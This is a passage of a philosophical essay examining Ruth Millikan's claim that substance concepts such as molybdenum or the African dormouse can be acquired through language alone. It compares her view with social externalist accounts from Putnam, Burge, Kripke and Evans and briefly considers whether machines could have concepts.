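# Can a Concept Be Acquired Through Language Alone? Millikan on Substance Concepts, and the Case of Machines

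## What Millikan means by a substance and a substance concept

Ruth Millikan is an American philosopher of mind, language and biology. Since the 1980s she has developed a theory of what it is to have a concept of something. The theory implies that a person can acquire a concept of a thing entirely by hearing or reading about it. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, gives Aristotle, African dormice and molybdenum as examples.

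Most people who have heard of the metal molybdenum could not pick it out from a tray of grey metals, and many don't know any fact that is true only of it. Yet they can wonder what it costs, ask a chemist what it is good for, and hold false beliefs about it. To be wrong about molybdenum, a person must already be thinking of it, and it is puzzling how someone can do that without being able to recognise or define it. More knowledge does not obviously help. Millikan (2000) observes in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* that a non-chemist who learns that molybdenum is the element with atomic number 42 is no better at telling when it is in front of her. Millikan's solution depends on what she thinks concepts are for, which in turn depends on what sort of thing they are concepts of.

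### Substances

Millikan takes the word "substance" from Aristotle and uses it for individuals (Mama, the Empire State Building), stuffs (milk, gold) and kinds (mice, chairs). In Millikan's account, a person can learn something from one encounter with any of these that still holds at the next. Someone who finds out that Xavier knows Greek can rely on it when she next meets him, and if she sees a cat eat fish, she can expect other cats to eat fish. Some facts don't carry over, such as the cat being black or Xavier being asleep. Those that do are mostly just probable, since some cats dislike fish and a stroke could erase Xavier's Greek. "The red square" is not a substance, because meeting one red square teaches a person nothing about the next beyond what she could learn separately about red things and about squares.

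The properties must carry over for a reason rather than by luck, and the reasons vary. Samples of a chemical element share an inner structure. Cats resemble one another because they inherit copies of the same genes. Chairs are alike partly because makers copy designs and partly because human legs and backs come in a limited range of sizes. Xavier today resembles Xavier yesterday because the earlier Xavier turned into the later one. Millikan calls a kind a "real kind" when such a reason makes its members alike. A nominal kind, by contrast, is one that people create by deciding to put certain things under one label. A thinker need not know the reason. People could tell a dog from a cat long before anyone could explain why the members of a species are alike.

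The category of substances has a loose boundary. In *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, a reply to commentators, Millikan accepts that some things are better substances than others because they support more predictions or safer ones. She also takes back her earlier remark that there is nothing to learn about white things, noting that they get dirty easily, show up in dim light and stay cool in the sun. But if the world is full of overlapping substances, some further fact has to settle which of them a given thought is about.

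### Concepts as abilities

Remembering facts about a substance is useful because most of its properties are hidden most of the time. Sugar's sweetness is apparent only when someone tastes it, and Xavier is seldom speaking Greek when one runs into him. But if a substance appears different each time a thinker encounters it, she may not recognize it, and then she can't use what she has learned about it.

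Millikan illustrates the point with yogurt. Suppose a hungry person knows that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the refrigerator, but her mind represents yogurt with a diamond in the first fact and a heart in the second, and nothing marks the two symbols as standing for the same stuff. (Millikan calls this picture of mental symbols a caricature; the mind might mark sameness in some other way.) She goes hungry because she cannot conclude that there is something good to eat in the refrigerator. To draw that conclusion, a thinker must treat the yogurt in both facts as the same thing.

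For Millikan, a substance concept is the ability to reidentify a substance, or recognise it as the same again, in order to gather and use information about it. The ability is fallible and usually has many parts. People can recognise a relative by face, voice, footsteps, handwriting or a familiar coat. Any of these signs can mislead, and none of them defines the relative. Millikan counts words among such signs, so a person who hears "molybdenum" and connects what follows with what she has already heard about the metal is reidentifying it.

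Millikan's theory relies on a distinction between an ability and a disposition, meaning whatever a person would in fact do. Someone who can walk may still trip. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in the *Introduction* to *Millikan and Her Critics*, summarise her view that having an ability means being disposed to succeed, if one tries, under the conditions that accounted for one's past successes. If a man mistakes a stranger for his wife in thick fog, this does not show that his concept of his wife covers the stranger, because he did not learn to recognise her in those conditions.

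Millikan bases her distinction between a concept and a conception on two senses in which abilities can be "the same". One person ties a shoelace by making a single loop and winding the other lace around it; another makes two loops and knots them together. They have the same ability if only the result counts, but different abilities if the method counts too. Similarly, a child and an organic chemist can both identify sugar and learn about it, so Millikan says they share the concept of sugar. A person's conception of a substance consists of her ways of identifying it and her expectations about which of its properties will stay the same. The chemist has better tests for sugar and asks better questions about it, so her conception differs from the child's. Two competent speakers can think of the same substance even if their conceptions of it don't overlap at all.

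Millikan has since changed her vocabulary. In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) uses "unicept" for one person's own store of information about a thing, including the links that hold it together, and keeps "concept" for what several people can share. Her account of reference (what a thought or word is about) has not changed. A unicept is about whatever it has been collecting information about.

### Templates and confusions

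Recognising a substance is of little use to someone who doesn't know what can be learned about it. One can ask how tall Mama is but not how tall gold is. Gold has a melting point, while chairs as such do not, though a particular plastic chair may. Broad categories such as person, animal species and chemical element therefore come with what Millikan calls substance templates, which are sets of questions that make sense for every member, although the answers differ between members. Every element, for example, has some atomic number and some electrical conductivity.

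Millikan holds that having a genuine substance concept requires some grasp of the right template. This grasp is nearly all the newspaper reader has to go on with molybdenum. She knows it is a metal, so she knows that it melts at some temperature and that it makes no sense to ask what it eats. Sometimes the name alone is enough to indicate the template. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, point to the ending "-ium" as a hint that a word names a metal, though the hint can mislead, as with helium.

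A concept can also be equivocal, merging information about two substances as if they were one. If someone meets a pair of twins on different days and takes them for one man, she will credit him with the job of one and the wife of the other. Science has had equivocal concepts too, such as the one that combined weight and mass before physicists distinguished them. Ryder and colleagues add jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The opposite fault is redundancy, as when ancient astronomers had separate concepts of the evening star and the morning star, both of which are Venus.

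Equivocation tends to show up as contradictions. Someone who mistakes two men for one, for example, may conclude that he was in Leeds this morning and in Lisbon at noon, which is impossible. Millikan supposes that people have some mechanism that detects such contradictions and splits the confused concept. Shea, in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'*, finds this plausible but says psychologists have hardly investigated it.

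### The case against descriptionism

Millikan argues chiefly against descriptionism. In its classical form, this view says that a concept refers to whatever fits a description the thinker has in mind, so that to think of Aristotle is to think of, say, the teacher of Alexander. Millikan later explained that she had meant to reject, more broadly, any theory on which a thinker's conception determines what their concept refers to. That includes theories without descriptions, on which a concept covers whatever the thinker would apply it to. Such theories are attractive because they explain how a concept can refer to something in the world. The thinker sets a condition, and the concept refers to whatever meets it.

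Her best-known argument concerns small children. The linguist George Lakoff wrote in 1987 that two-year-olds have different categories from adults, since they commonly call lions and tigers "kitty". Millikan questions this, because the children may think that a tiger is a kitty grown big, in which case they mean what adults mean and are mistaken about tigers. She compares this to a story about her own mother at the age of three. The girl's father had lost his beard since she last saw him, and she firmly took him for "Uncle Albert". The girl was mistaken about who the man was, and nobody would conclude that she used "Uncle Albert" as a name for both men. Likewise, a child who can half ride a bicycle has half learned to ride a bicycle, rather than fully learned some other skill.

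The Uncle Albert story is convincing against the idea that a name refers to whatever its user would apply it to. It is less convincing against a descriptionist who credits the girl with a richer description, such as "the man who visits on Sundays and is not Papa", because her father does not fit that description. The tiger case is weaker still, and Millikan has given up part of it. A child who calls all cats, large and small, "kitty" hears facts about house cats from her parents and sees lions at the zoo, and she combines all this information in one concept. Millikan therefore concedes that the child's concept is equivocal between house cats and felines in general.

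She also has a more general argument against the richer kind of description. If a concept refers to its object through features such as "striped" or "bearded", something must still make the thinker's idea of stripes an idea of stripes, and people misjudge features just as they misjudge cats. The usual reply is that people recognise features correctly in normal conditions. But the normal conditions for seeing the shape of a mountain are quite unlike those for seeing the shape of a flea, and it would be circular to define them as the conditions in which people get the shape right. If a philosopher finds a definition that isn't circular, Millikan sees no reason why it should not apply directly to recognising cats, without bringing in features. The argument shows that some ideas must get their reference without descriptions, and it removes the main motive for introducing descriptions at all,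 though it does not prove that they never fix reference.

### What fixes reference instead

Millikan holds that the relation between a concept and its object is historical. On her account, a concept is of one substance rather than another because the thinker has been tracking that substance and picking up information about it, and because dealings with it, or with things of its sort, have tuned the thinker's ability to recognise it. In *Reply to Nick Shea*, she gives an example in which Bing meets Tweedledee, Bang meets Tweedledum, and each remembers exactly the same things about the man he met. Bing is nevertheless thinking of Tweedledee and Bang of Tweedledum, because that is where their information came from.

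However, a concept's history alone does not determine what it is about. The child at the zoo has taken in information from tigers as well as from cats, and if everything that caused a concept counted as part of what it is about, nobody could ever misapply one. Millikan therefore draws on biology to distinguish what a concept has responded to from what it is supposed to respond to. A frog that snaps at a passing pellet has made a mistake, because its snapping is supposed to catch prey.

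Millikan uses the notion of a proper function, which is roughly what a thing is for, as fixed by the history that explains why it exists. Hearts exist today because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, so pumping blood is the proper function of a heart, even a diseased one that cannot do it. Millikan holds that a function can also be relational, which leaves room for concepts of new things, such as molybdenum, that natural selection never shaped a human brain to think about. The mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour, for example, has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If the animal sits on a pattern that no chameleon has met before, the mechanism has the function of producing that pattern, as Ryder and colleagues explain. In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), Millikan applies the same reasoning to a newly hatched duckling, whose imprinting mechanism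 has the function of enabling it to track its mother. If the mother is Samantha, the function is to enable it to track Samantha.

Human concept formation would be a far more flexible case. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff gives the example of a person who hears of democracy for the first time. Her concept-forming mechanisms have the general function of producing a concept of whatever she has just come across, so on this occasion their function is to produce a concept of democracy. That concept then has the function of collecting information about democracy. Roloff is answering the philosopher Justin Garson, who doubted that functions derived in this way could extend to microwave ovens or communism. The answer succeeds if the mechanisms are as general as Roloff supposes, which is a claim about human psychology that Roloff presents as plausible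 but not as experimentally established.

A second worry is whether Millikan's account can settle exactly which substance a concept is about. A student who dissects a frog called Kermit is in contact with Kermit, with frogs and with animal tissue all at once. Millikan says that which one she is learning about depends on whether she goes on to apply the lesson only to Kermit or to frogs in general. That is sensible, but it means that the thinker's own habits help settle reference, if only among substances she has really met. Shea similarly doubts that checking for contradictions can always narrow a concept down to one object, and he warns that if Millikan adds mechanisms that set a target in advance, she may let some descriptionism back in. Millikan thinks that when a concept has developed abnormally enough, there is no point in insisting on an exact answer.

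### The limited claim and the general claim

This helps explain how someone who has merely heard of molybdenum can think of it. She thinks of molybdenum because the metal is the source of the information she has been collecting under its name, and because the purpose of her new concept is to collect information about it. Whether she can really acquire such a concept from a word is a separate question. If she can, two conclusions might follow, one much stronger than the other.

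The limited claim is that someone who already has concepts from seeing, touching and handling things can acquire further concepts through language alone, such as the concepts of Aristotle, molybdenum and the African dormouse. Everyone who has learned of molybdenum from a newspaper has also seen and handled ordinary objects.

The general claim is that a thinker could acquire all her concepts through language, without ever having perceived anything except words. Millikan's examples do not establish this. The newspaper reader knows what to ask about molybdenum because she has the template for metals, and she may have that template only because she has burnt her hand on a pan. For the general claim to hold, language would have to supply the templates as well. The claim is also about a single thinker, and leaves open whether a whole community could acquire its concepts through language alone.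 Papineau and Shea point out that a concept could not have the function of tracking a substance if everyone who ever had it got it from someone else's words, so the substance itself must have played a part somewhere in the concept's history.

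## Millikan's claim that a word can be enough

Children and adults have many concepts of things they have never met and could not pick out, such as molybdenum and Aristotle. In *Substance Concepts Through Language*, the sixth chapter of *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Millikan (2000) admits that this seems to conflict with her account of a concept as an ability to recognise something. Definitions do not explain these concepts, because people who have only heard of a substance often know no description that uniquely fits it.

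Millikan resolves the problem by counting words among the ways of recognising a substance. In her 1998 article, she concludes that people can, and often do, have a concept of a substance "entirely through the medium of language", without being able to recognise the substance when they encounter it directly.

### The argument step by step

Millikan does not number her steps, but her argument runs roughly as follows.

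1. To have a concept of a substance is to be able to recognise it again, fallibly, so as to gather and use information about it. No particular way of recognising it is essential.
2. A person can recognise a substance through any medium that regularly carries information about it, once she has learned to read that medium.
3. Speech regularly carries information about substances.
4. Someone who learns a word for a substance learns to recognise information about that substance when it reaches her in speech.
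5. So a person can have this way of recognising a substance and no other, and still have a concept of it.

The conclusion needs more support than the opening premise provides. No particular leg of a stool is essential, since another could replace it, but a stool cannot stand on one leg. Similarly, someone could agree that people can do without sight, or without touch, and still hold that they need at least one way of recognising a thing besides its name. Millikan therefore has to show that hearing about a substance can, by itself, serve the purpose people have concepts for.

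The premise about speech comes from Millikan's general account of language, which she often explains using bees. *The Language - Thought Partnership* (Millikan 2014) describes how a honey bee's dance varies with the location of the nectar it has found, so that other bees guided by the dance arrive at the flowers. Similarly, changing "the milk is on the table" to "the milk is in the refrigerator" changes where the milk must be for the sentence to be true. This can be useful even if some sentences are false, just as the blink reflex is worth having even though people blink at many things that would never have hit them in the eye. Speakers go on talking and hearers go on listening because the practice serves them both often enough.

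Millikan grants that it sounds odd to describe learning a word for a substance as learning to identify the substance, but she compares learning the word to learning what the substance looks like. In both cases the learner comes to treat certain patterns reaching her senses as signs of that substance, and stores what she learns from them as information about it. Words are also much easier to recognise than most of the things they name. All the words in a language are made from a small stock of sounds, and an infant who has mastered those sounds can tell when she hears the same word again. A learner would need some chemistry to recognise molybdenum itself rather than its name.

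### Rain and television

Millikan's best-known illustration is the sound of rain. Rain makes one sound on a rooftop and another on the ground, and she says that when it falls on English speakers, it can sound like "Hey, guys, it's raining!" Pierre Jacob, in *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?*, quotes a version from her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, in which rain also sounds different on snow and on water. He traces the underlying view to 1984, when she wrote that understanding speech is usually "a form of direct perception of whatever speech is about".

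One might object that the person in the last case hears a sentence, not rain. Millikan replies that, by the same reasoning, a person indoors hears a noise, not the rain on the roof, and a television viewer sees a screen, not the newscaster. She thinks people can perceive any of these things, depending on what they attend to.

The chapter "Direct Perception Through Language" in the 2004 book supports this with an example from Millikan's own house, where a certain hum means that the dehumidifier has come on, and therefore that a power cut is over. A child may hear the hum as the sound of the power returning without knowing that there is a dehumidifier. In the same way, Millikan thinks, a hearer can go straight from the sound of a sentence about the rain to a thought about the rain, without first thinking about the sentence or what the speaker has in mind.

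Millikan admits two differences between hearing about a thing and perceiving it. A person who sees a cat also sees that it is there now and where it is relative to her, while a sentence about a cat usually shows neither. Perception is also seldom mistaken, whereas sentences are often false. Millikan answers both points with the example of television. A viewer sees the newscaster frown as immediately as she would in the studio, although the picture does not show where he is relative to her or, if it is recorded, when he frowned. Broadcasters can also easily create false appearances. These persist after the viewer learns the truth, just as a false sentence still presents the same false picture to a hearer who knows better.

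She also cites the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose experiments suggested that people believe what they hear or read more readily when a second task, such as counting backwards by threes, distracts them. That would fit the idea that hearers believe first and doubt only with effort, as they do with what they see. It is weaker evidence that hearing is a kind of perceiving, since people might also very quickly and effortlessly infer things about the world from what others say. One commentary on the article, *Why language is not a "direct medium"* (1998), rejects the comparison with perception outright.

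The argument about concepts can be made without that comparison, however. Millikan writes that what matters for her purpose is that people pick up information about substances by believing what they hear. A philosopher who thinks that hearers infer facts about rain from facts about speakers can agree that they end up with information about rain, and that the word lets them recognise it as information about rain. To resist the conclusion, he has to deny that this is enough for a concept.

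### Telling one John from another

Many people are named John, so hearers who relied only on the sound of the name often couldn't tell which John was meant. Millikan compares two Johns to twins, because their names sound alike as twins look alike. People often keep track of things by circumstances instead of by appearance. Someone who sees an elbow sticking out from behind a lamp may know it is John's because she saw him walk that way with a book a moment ago, even though she has noticed nothing distinctive about the elbow. Millikan thinks people also use circumstances to keep track of whom a name refers to.

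Suppose a woman has a brother called John and a dentist called John. Her mother, who has never met the dentist, calls to say that John has passed his driving test. The daughter stores the news as a fact about her brother, because she knows which John her mother is likely to have news about. If her mother then says that "he" is delighted, the daughter can also use grammar to tell that the pronoun refers to the same John.

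Sounds other than words can be ambiguous in the same way. In Millikan's summer cabin, a hum just like the dehumidifier's comes from the refrigerator and means that the propane has not run out. A person has to know which house she is in to interpret the hum correctly. Similarly, a hearer needs to know something about who is speaking and on what occasion, so recognising a substance by its name requires more than recognising the name itself.

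### The African dormouse

Millikan tells the reader that, by mentioning African dormice, she has just given a concept of them to anyone who had none, and that the reader can now think of them at night and wonder what they are like. Her one condition is that the reader has gathered from the name what sorts of questions to ask.

A reader who has never come across an African dormouse gathers from the name that it is an animal, is probably something like a mouse, and lives in Africa. Papineau and Shea point out that this already indicates which properties are likely to hold throughout the kind, namely those that usually hold throughout a species of mammal. The reader can therefore ask what African dormice eat, how large they grow and whether they hibernate, and she knows that questions about their melting point or manufacturer don't apply. She can also expect that a zoologist who has carefully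 examined the internal organs of one African dormouse will have learned about those of the rest.

Now suppose a colleague tells her that African dormice come out only at night. She recognises the name and adds this to the little she already knows about them. Some weeks later she reads that the owls in a certain African forest live on small nocturnal animals, and it occurs to her that the owls may eat African dormice. She can think of this only because she has stored the animal's likely size, which she guessed from the name, and its habits, which she learned from her colleague, as facts about one kind of animal. The hungry person with the yogurt in her refrigerator failed to do this. The reader has gathered and used information about African dormice, all of which came to her in words.

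She could make mistakes without her concept becoming confused. If her colleague was wrong and African dormice are active at noon, she has a false belief about African dormice. Her concept becomes equivocal if she merges what she hears about them with what she hears about something else. An English neighbour might tell her about the dormice in his hedge, which are a different species, and she might suppose that he and her colleague were talking about the same animal. In her reply to commentators, Millikan compares this kind of mistake to mixing up a person one knows only from telephone calls with somebody else one has glimpsed at the beach. When someone makes such a mistake about a word, people tend to say that she doesn't know what the word means. Millikan remarks that they could equally say, in the same sense, that someone who mixes up the caller doesn't know the meaning of the voice on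 the telephone.

The dormouse is not Millikan's clearest example, because "African dormouse" is itself a short description. A reader who already knew about dormice and Africa could form the thought from those parts, as a descriptionist would expect. Millikan's discussion of red sulphur suggests an answer. Red sulphur is a distinct form of sulphur with its own properties. One person may think of it merely as sulphur that is red. Another may treat it as something to find out about, expecting to discover more facts that hold from sample to sample and more ways of recognising it. Only the second person has a substance concept of red sulphur. By that test, the reader who lies awake wondering about African dormice has a substance concept of them. Molybdenum is still the better example, because its name gives a descriptionist much less to work with.

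### A word, a template and some grammar

The psychologist Josef Perner, who commented on the 1998 article, found it unintuitive that so little could amount to a concept. Millikan says she sympathises, then states her minimum. A person can have a substance concept if she has a word for the substance, grasps the substance template that goes with it, and knows enough of the relevant grammar. The word lets her recognise when someone is giving her information about the substance, and the template lets her know what there is to find out. Without some grammar, she could not tell whether a speaker was saying that owls eat dormice or that dormice eat owls.

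Millikan defends this minimum by arguing that concepts improve by degrees. The dormouse reader can keep learning about the animal and may one day recognise it by sight, but Millikan denies that some special ingredient turns what the reader has into a real concept at a particular moment. Millikan may be right, but this does not settle Perner's doubt. Men can go bald gradually, with no particular hair making the difference, and some men are still plainly not bald. Similarly, a critic could accept that concepts come in degrees and still say that a word with its template falls short of the lowest degree.

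Millikan is more cautious about whether someone who can follow a substance only by its name knows what the name means. Almost every adult may have mastered certain ways of recognizing some substances, and in one sense of "meaning", children do not fully know what the word means until they have mastered these too. Millikan concedes that, in this sense, the ability to follow a substance only by its name is not nearly enough. But she then asks whether her readers know, in the same sense, what "molybdenum" or "brisket" means, and advises them not to get into a verbal dispute about it.

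Concepts that start this thin seldom stay thin. Millikan describes new words as seed crystals around which fuller concepts quickly form. Once a child has the word, she can collect everything she hears said with it, even if she hears it months apart and from different people. Students take minutes or hours to learn scientific concepts that researchers took generations to develop. And a person who already has the word and knows something about what it stands for often finds it easier to learn to recognise the thing itself. As an extreme case, Millikan mentions the deafblind writer Helen Keller, who later said she could hardly think before she had language.

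Words can also clear up confusion. A child who stores facts about tigers and house cats together has a chance to separate them when she notices that adults use different words for the two. Millikan adds that the adults must have adequate concepts themselves. A student who lived before people distinguished weight from mass would have learned the confusion along with the word.

### From concepts to unicepts

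Millikan kept the claim as she changed the theory around it. According to Metapsychology's review of *Varieties of Meaning*, the 2004 book sets it within a larger thesis, that people usually read words in exactly the same way as natural signs such as tracks or dark clouds. In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), she divided the work of a concept between a unicept, a person's store of information about a thing, and a unitracker, the mechanism that recognises incoming information as being about that thing and adds it to that store. Dorit Bar-On reports in *Summary Notes*, a chapter-by-chapter guide that Millikan lightly edited, that a unitracker is sometimes only the ability to recognise a name. Two people may then both collect information about Napoleon even if the only means of recognising him they share is the word "Napoleon".

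The book also develops one of the differences that she conceded in 1998. Millikan now distinguishes attached signs, which show where and when something is in relation to the perceiver, from detached signs, which do not. The sight of a cat is an attached sign, and nearly all sentences are detached ones. She suggests that other animals may be able to read only attached signs, and that this may be a basic divide between their minds and human ones. The distinction raises a problem for her, because a duckling can start to track its mother when she is in front of it, but someone who has only heard of Napoleon has never had him in front of them, so something else must direct their new unicept at him. Millikan answers that the name does this. Normally, people have kept a name in use because it helps them to pass on information about one thing, so a hearer who sets up a unicept in response to the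 name sets it up for that thing.

A word can be enough for a concept only if it stands for something real. Millikan calls a would-be unicept with no target a "vacucept". Her examples include Santa Claus and caloric, the fluid that chemists once took heat to be. An eighteenth-century reader who learned the word "caloric" also had a template for stuffs and all the grammar she needed, but she had no way of telling that her position differed from that of someone who had learned the word "oxygen". The same condition applies to words such as "electron" and "democracy", which stand for things that nobody seems to perceive. Bar-On reports Millikan's reply that anyone who speaks knowledgeably about such things relies on evidence that once reached somebody's senses, though not necessarily the speaker's or the hearer's.

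By 2025 Millikan was using the speed of word learning as an argument against shared definitions. In her post on unicepts, she observes that a normal child learns about 40,000 words in fourteen years. She finds it incredible that adults silently pass on 40,000 definitions as well, when nobody has any idea how they would do it. On her view, the child acquires with each word a place to collect information. She compares a unicept to a nest of leads, each connecting to unicepts of the properties and relations the thing supposedly has, and adds that too little is known about the brain to say how it builds one.

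In his commentary on the post, Shea asks whether this kind of collecting always gives a unicept a definite object. Millikan's view that the world falls into natural clusters helps, because a thinker who is roughly in touch with cats is in touch with a cluster that has fairly clear limits. But Shea doubts that such clusters exist for everything people can think about, and gives a short-lived musical genre and a particular shade of colour as examples. The doubt seems more serious for concepts acquired through words alone. Someone who has heard conflicting things about a local style of music can go and listen to it if people still play it. If it died out before anyone recorded it, she can only compare different people's descriptions, and they may have drawn its limits differently. Shea also questions the new vocabulary, suggesting that Millikan has given a better account of concepts rather than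 discovered something to replace them. He points out that by her own theory, she and her rivals are probably talking about the same thing.

### Does she assert only the limited claim?

Some of Millikan's statements sound very general. In 1998 she wrote that a person who grasps the sounds of a language and the rudiments of its grammar can acquire "an embryo concept of every substance named in that language". This may seem to imply the general claim that someone could acquire all her concepts this way.

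Even if any one substance concept can be acquired through words, it does not follow that all of them can be. A person may be able to buy any one of the houses in a street but not all of them, because each purchase draws on the same savings. A reader can learn of any one substance through words while relying on what she knows about others, as all the readers in Millikan's examples do. The reader who first hears of African dormice has probably seen mice, or at least cats and birds. Someone who knows Aristotle only from books has met other people. Both also know how conversations work and have a rough idea of who knows what, and hearers use this kind of knowledge to keep the two Johns apart.

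Millikan also says that people have some concepts before they have any language. Infants recognise their mothers, and dogs recognise their masters. She describes the ability to follow objects with the eyes, hands and other parts of the body as the bottom layer on which conceptions of substances are built. In *Beyond Concepts* she denies that there is purely linguistic understanding and writes, "Understanding language is buried in understanding the world as a whole." Her claim that a word can be enough is therefore a limited one.

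It is less clear whether she must deny the general claim. Her remarks about infants describe how human beings develop, and her evidence for them is that infants and dogs recognise individuals. This does not show that every possible thinker must start in the same way. The five steps do not mention earlier perception either. It comes in through the template, and Millikan thinks that human beings may owe some of their grasp of templates to evolution. A thinker who had words and grammar, and who got templates from a source other than her own senses, would meet the minimum in the 1998 reply. But the inborn help Millikan has in mind belongs to creatures that go on to look at things and handle them, and she gives no example of a mind that uses a template without ever having done so.

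### Machines

Millikan has written very little about whether a machine could have concepts. In the 1998 reply she notes that two of her commentators, Angelo Cangelosi and Domenico Parisi, would credit even computers with substance concepts. She mentions this alongside a question about animals without language, to make the point that her theory is about cognition in general, not words. She neither objects to the idea nor endorses it, and a passing remark from 1998 is slight evidence of what she would think of a language model. Her 2025 post does not mention machines.

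When machines appear in her work, they usually help people find things out. She compares a person who talks to her to a camera, a radio, a CAT scanner and a microscope, because each picks up patterns from its surroundings and passes them on in another form. The comparison is about what the listener gains, so it leaves open whether a machine that passes on sentences has any concepts of its own. Her definition of proper functions is more relevant to that question, because it includes the purposes that makers intend their artefacts to serve, so a thing can have proper functions without having evolved. For a machine to have a substance concept on her account, something in it would need the more specific function of recognising a substance again and collecting information about it.

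## The view that hearers borrow concepts from other speakers

Many philosophers agree with Millikan that a newspaper reader can think about molybdenum, but they think the reader does so by relying on other speakers, some of whom can tell molybdenum from other metals. This is a form of social externalism, the view that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on what the associated word means in her community. Philosophers often say that such a hearer borrows her concept. Theories of borrowing differ on what the hearer gets from other speakers and what she has to do to get it.

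### Elms and beeches

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam says that he can't tell an elm from a beech. He has the same idea of both, that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms and not to beeches. To show that nothing in his mind explains this, he imagines Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that its people have swapped the two words. Putnam's double there matches him molecule for molecule but refers to beeches when he says "elm", so the difference in reference must come from outside their heads.

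Putnam thinks people can use a word for something they can't recognise because there is a division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. All of them need the word "gold", but only the testers need to know how to recognise the metal, since the others can consult them. The community therefore has a way of recognising gold that most of its members lack. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes several people to run. He does not think every word is like this. Speakers need no experts to use "chair", and "water" did not depend on experts before the rise of chemistry.

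Putnam expects an ordinary speaker to know a stereotype, a rough description of what things of the kind are normally like. He says the stereotype for molybdenum may be only that it is a metal. This is close to Millikan's minimum of a word, a template and some grammar, and Millikan agrees that she and Putnam are describing the same basic phenomenon. She objects that Putnam explained what words refer to but left obscure what goes on in the mind of someone who understands them.

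### Burge's patient

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that the community helps to determine what people think, as well as what their words mean. One could accept Putnam's argument about words without accepting this, and hold that a man who says "elm" has only a vague thought about some tree. Burge describes a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The man also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

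Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. His body, his pains and all the words he has ever heard or spoken are unchanged, but doctors there also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints, and dictionaries define it that way. There, the man uses the word correctly when he says he has arthritis in his thigh.

Finally, Burge concludes that the man in the second community cannot believe he has arthritis in his thigh, because the word he uses does not mean arthritis and he has no other word that does. It is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. The two men therefore have different beliefs, although they differ only in how the people around them use a word. A review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* describes this as the argument that brought social conventions into the account of what determines the content of thought.

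Critics have replied that the man had his own concept, one that covers thighs as well as joints. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* answers that no such private concept matches the man's understanding, because he takes that understanding to be only partial. On this reading, deference (readiness to let other speakers correct one's use of a word) matters a great deal. The critics' reply would be much more plausible if the man had told his doctor that he would go on calling the pain in his thigh "arthritis" whatever anyone else did. But he need not actually defer to anyone. Burge points out that the argument would be unaffected if the man had died as soon as he mentioned his thigh. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, holds that Burge's argument shows much less than both his supporters and his opponents have thought.

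### Chains, practices and traditions

Speakers today cannot ask anyone who knew Aristotle about him, as a patient can ask a doctor about arthritis. Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, gives an account of names that does not depend on experts. Someone first names a thing by pointing to it or describing it, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker must intend to refer to whatever the previous one referred to. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. If every speaker in the chain meets it, the last one refers to the thing first named, even if he knows nothing that singles it out.

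Kripke supports this with cases in which most of what people say about someone is false. Biblical scholars, he reports, generally hold that the prophet Jonah existed but was never swallowed by a fish and did not preach at Nineveh. If "Jonah" referred to whoever did those things, the scholars would be contradicting themselves, but Kripke thinks their claim makes sense.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans thought that a chain of intentions was too simple to explain what a name refers to. In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), he noted that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and that Marco Polo mistook it for the name of the island. Polo intended to use the word as his informants did, and later speakers followed him. On Kripke's account the name should still refer to part of the mainland, but it now refers to the island.

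In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans instead described a practice with two kinds of participant. Producers know the name's bearer at first hand, can recognise her, and bring new information about her into circulation. Consumers have only heard of her and depend on what producers and other consumers tell them. The name refers to whoever the producers know by it. This helps explain why "Madagascar" names the island, because people who lived there or sailed there came to use the name for it, and everybody else followed them. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) applies Evans's account to language models and thinks that, on this account, they can use names meaningfully but cannot be producers.

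Evans also held that a person may be able to refer to someone by name without being able to think about him. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, argues that this position is unstable. In Evans's example, a man in a pub overhears strangers talking about "Louis", meaning Louis XIII, and asks what Louis did next. Evans first allows that the man has asked about a particular person, then doubts it, because nothing the man is prepared to say or do connects him with that king rather than another. Sainsbury replies that the man is connected with Louis XIII, whether he knows it or not, because he got the name from people who were using it for Louis XIII. Sainsbury also holds that anyone who can ask about a person can think about him. On his view, a new user of a name defers to other users about what it refers to, not to their opinions about the referent, so he can defer to any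 user, expert or not.

In Laura and François Schroeter's theory, hearers borrow from a shared tradition rather than from any particular speaker. The Schroeters begin with a single person, whose thoughts about water over the years belong together because she takes for granted that they are all about the same stuff, without checking that each involves the same description. When she tries to work out what water really is, she looks for the answer that makes best sense of all these thoughts, not only today's. The Schroeters think something similar happens between people. A hearer normally takes for granted that other people's word "water" is about what she calls water. She thereby joins a shared representational tradition, and the word refers to whatever makes best sense of the tradition as a whole.

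The Schroeters apply this idea to moral words in *A Third Way in Metaethics* (2009). Two people may disagree about nearly every test for whether an act is right and still be arguing about the same thing, because each treats the other's word "right" as continuous with her own. The Schroeters compare speakers to jazz musicians, who respond to one another instead of following a score. A beginner can join in, and her contribution may slightly affect the outcome for everyone.

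### "Whatever people call molybdenum"

A descriptionist can accept all these cases and deny that they refute him. He can say that the newspaper reader has a description that fits only molybdenum, namely "whatever people call molybdenum", as soon as she hears the word. Her dependence on other speakers is then part of what she thinks, so the descriptionist does not need to appeal to facts she is unaware of.

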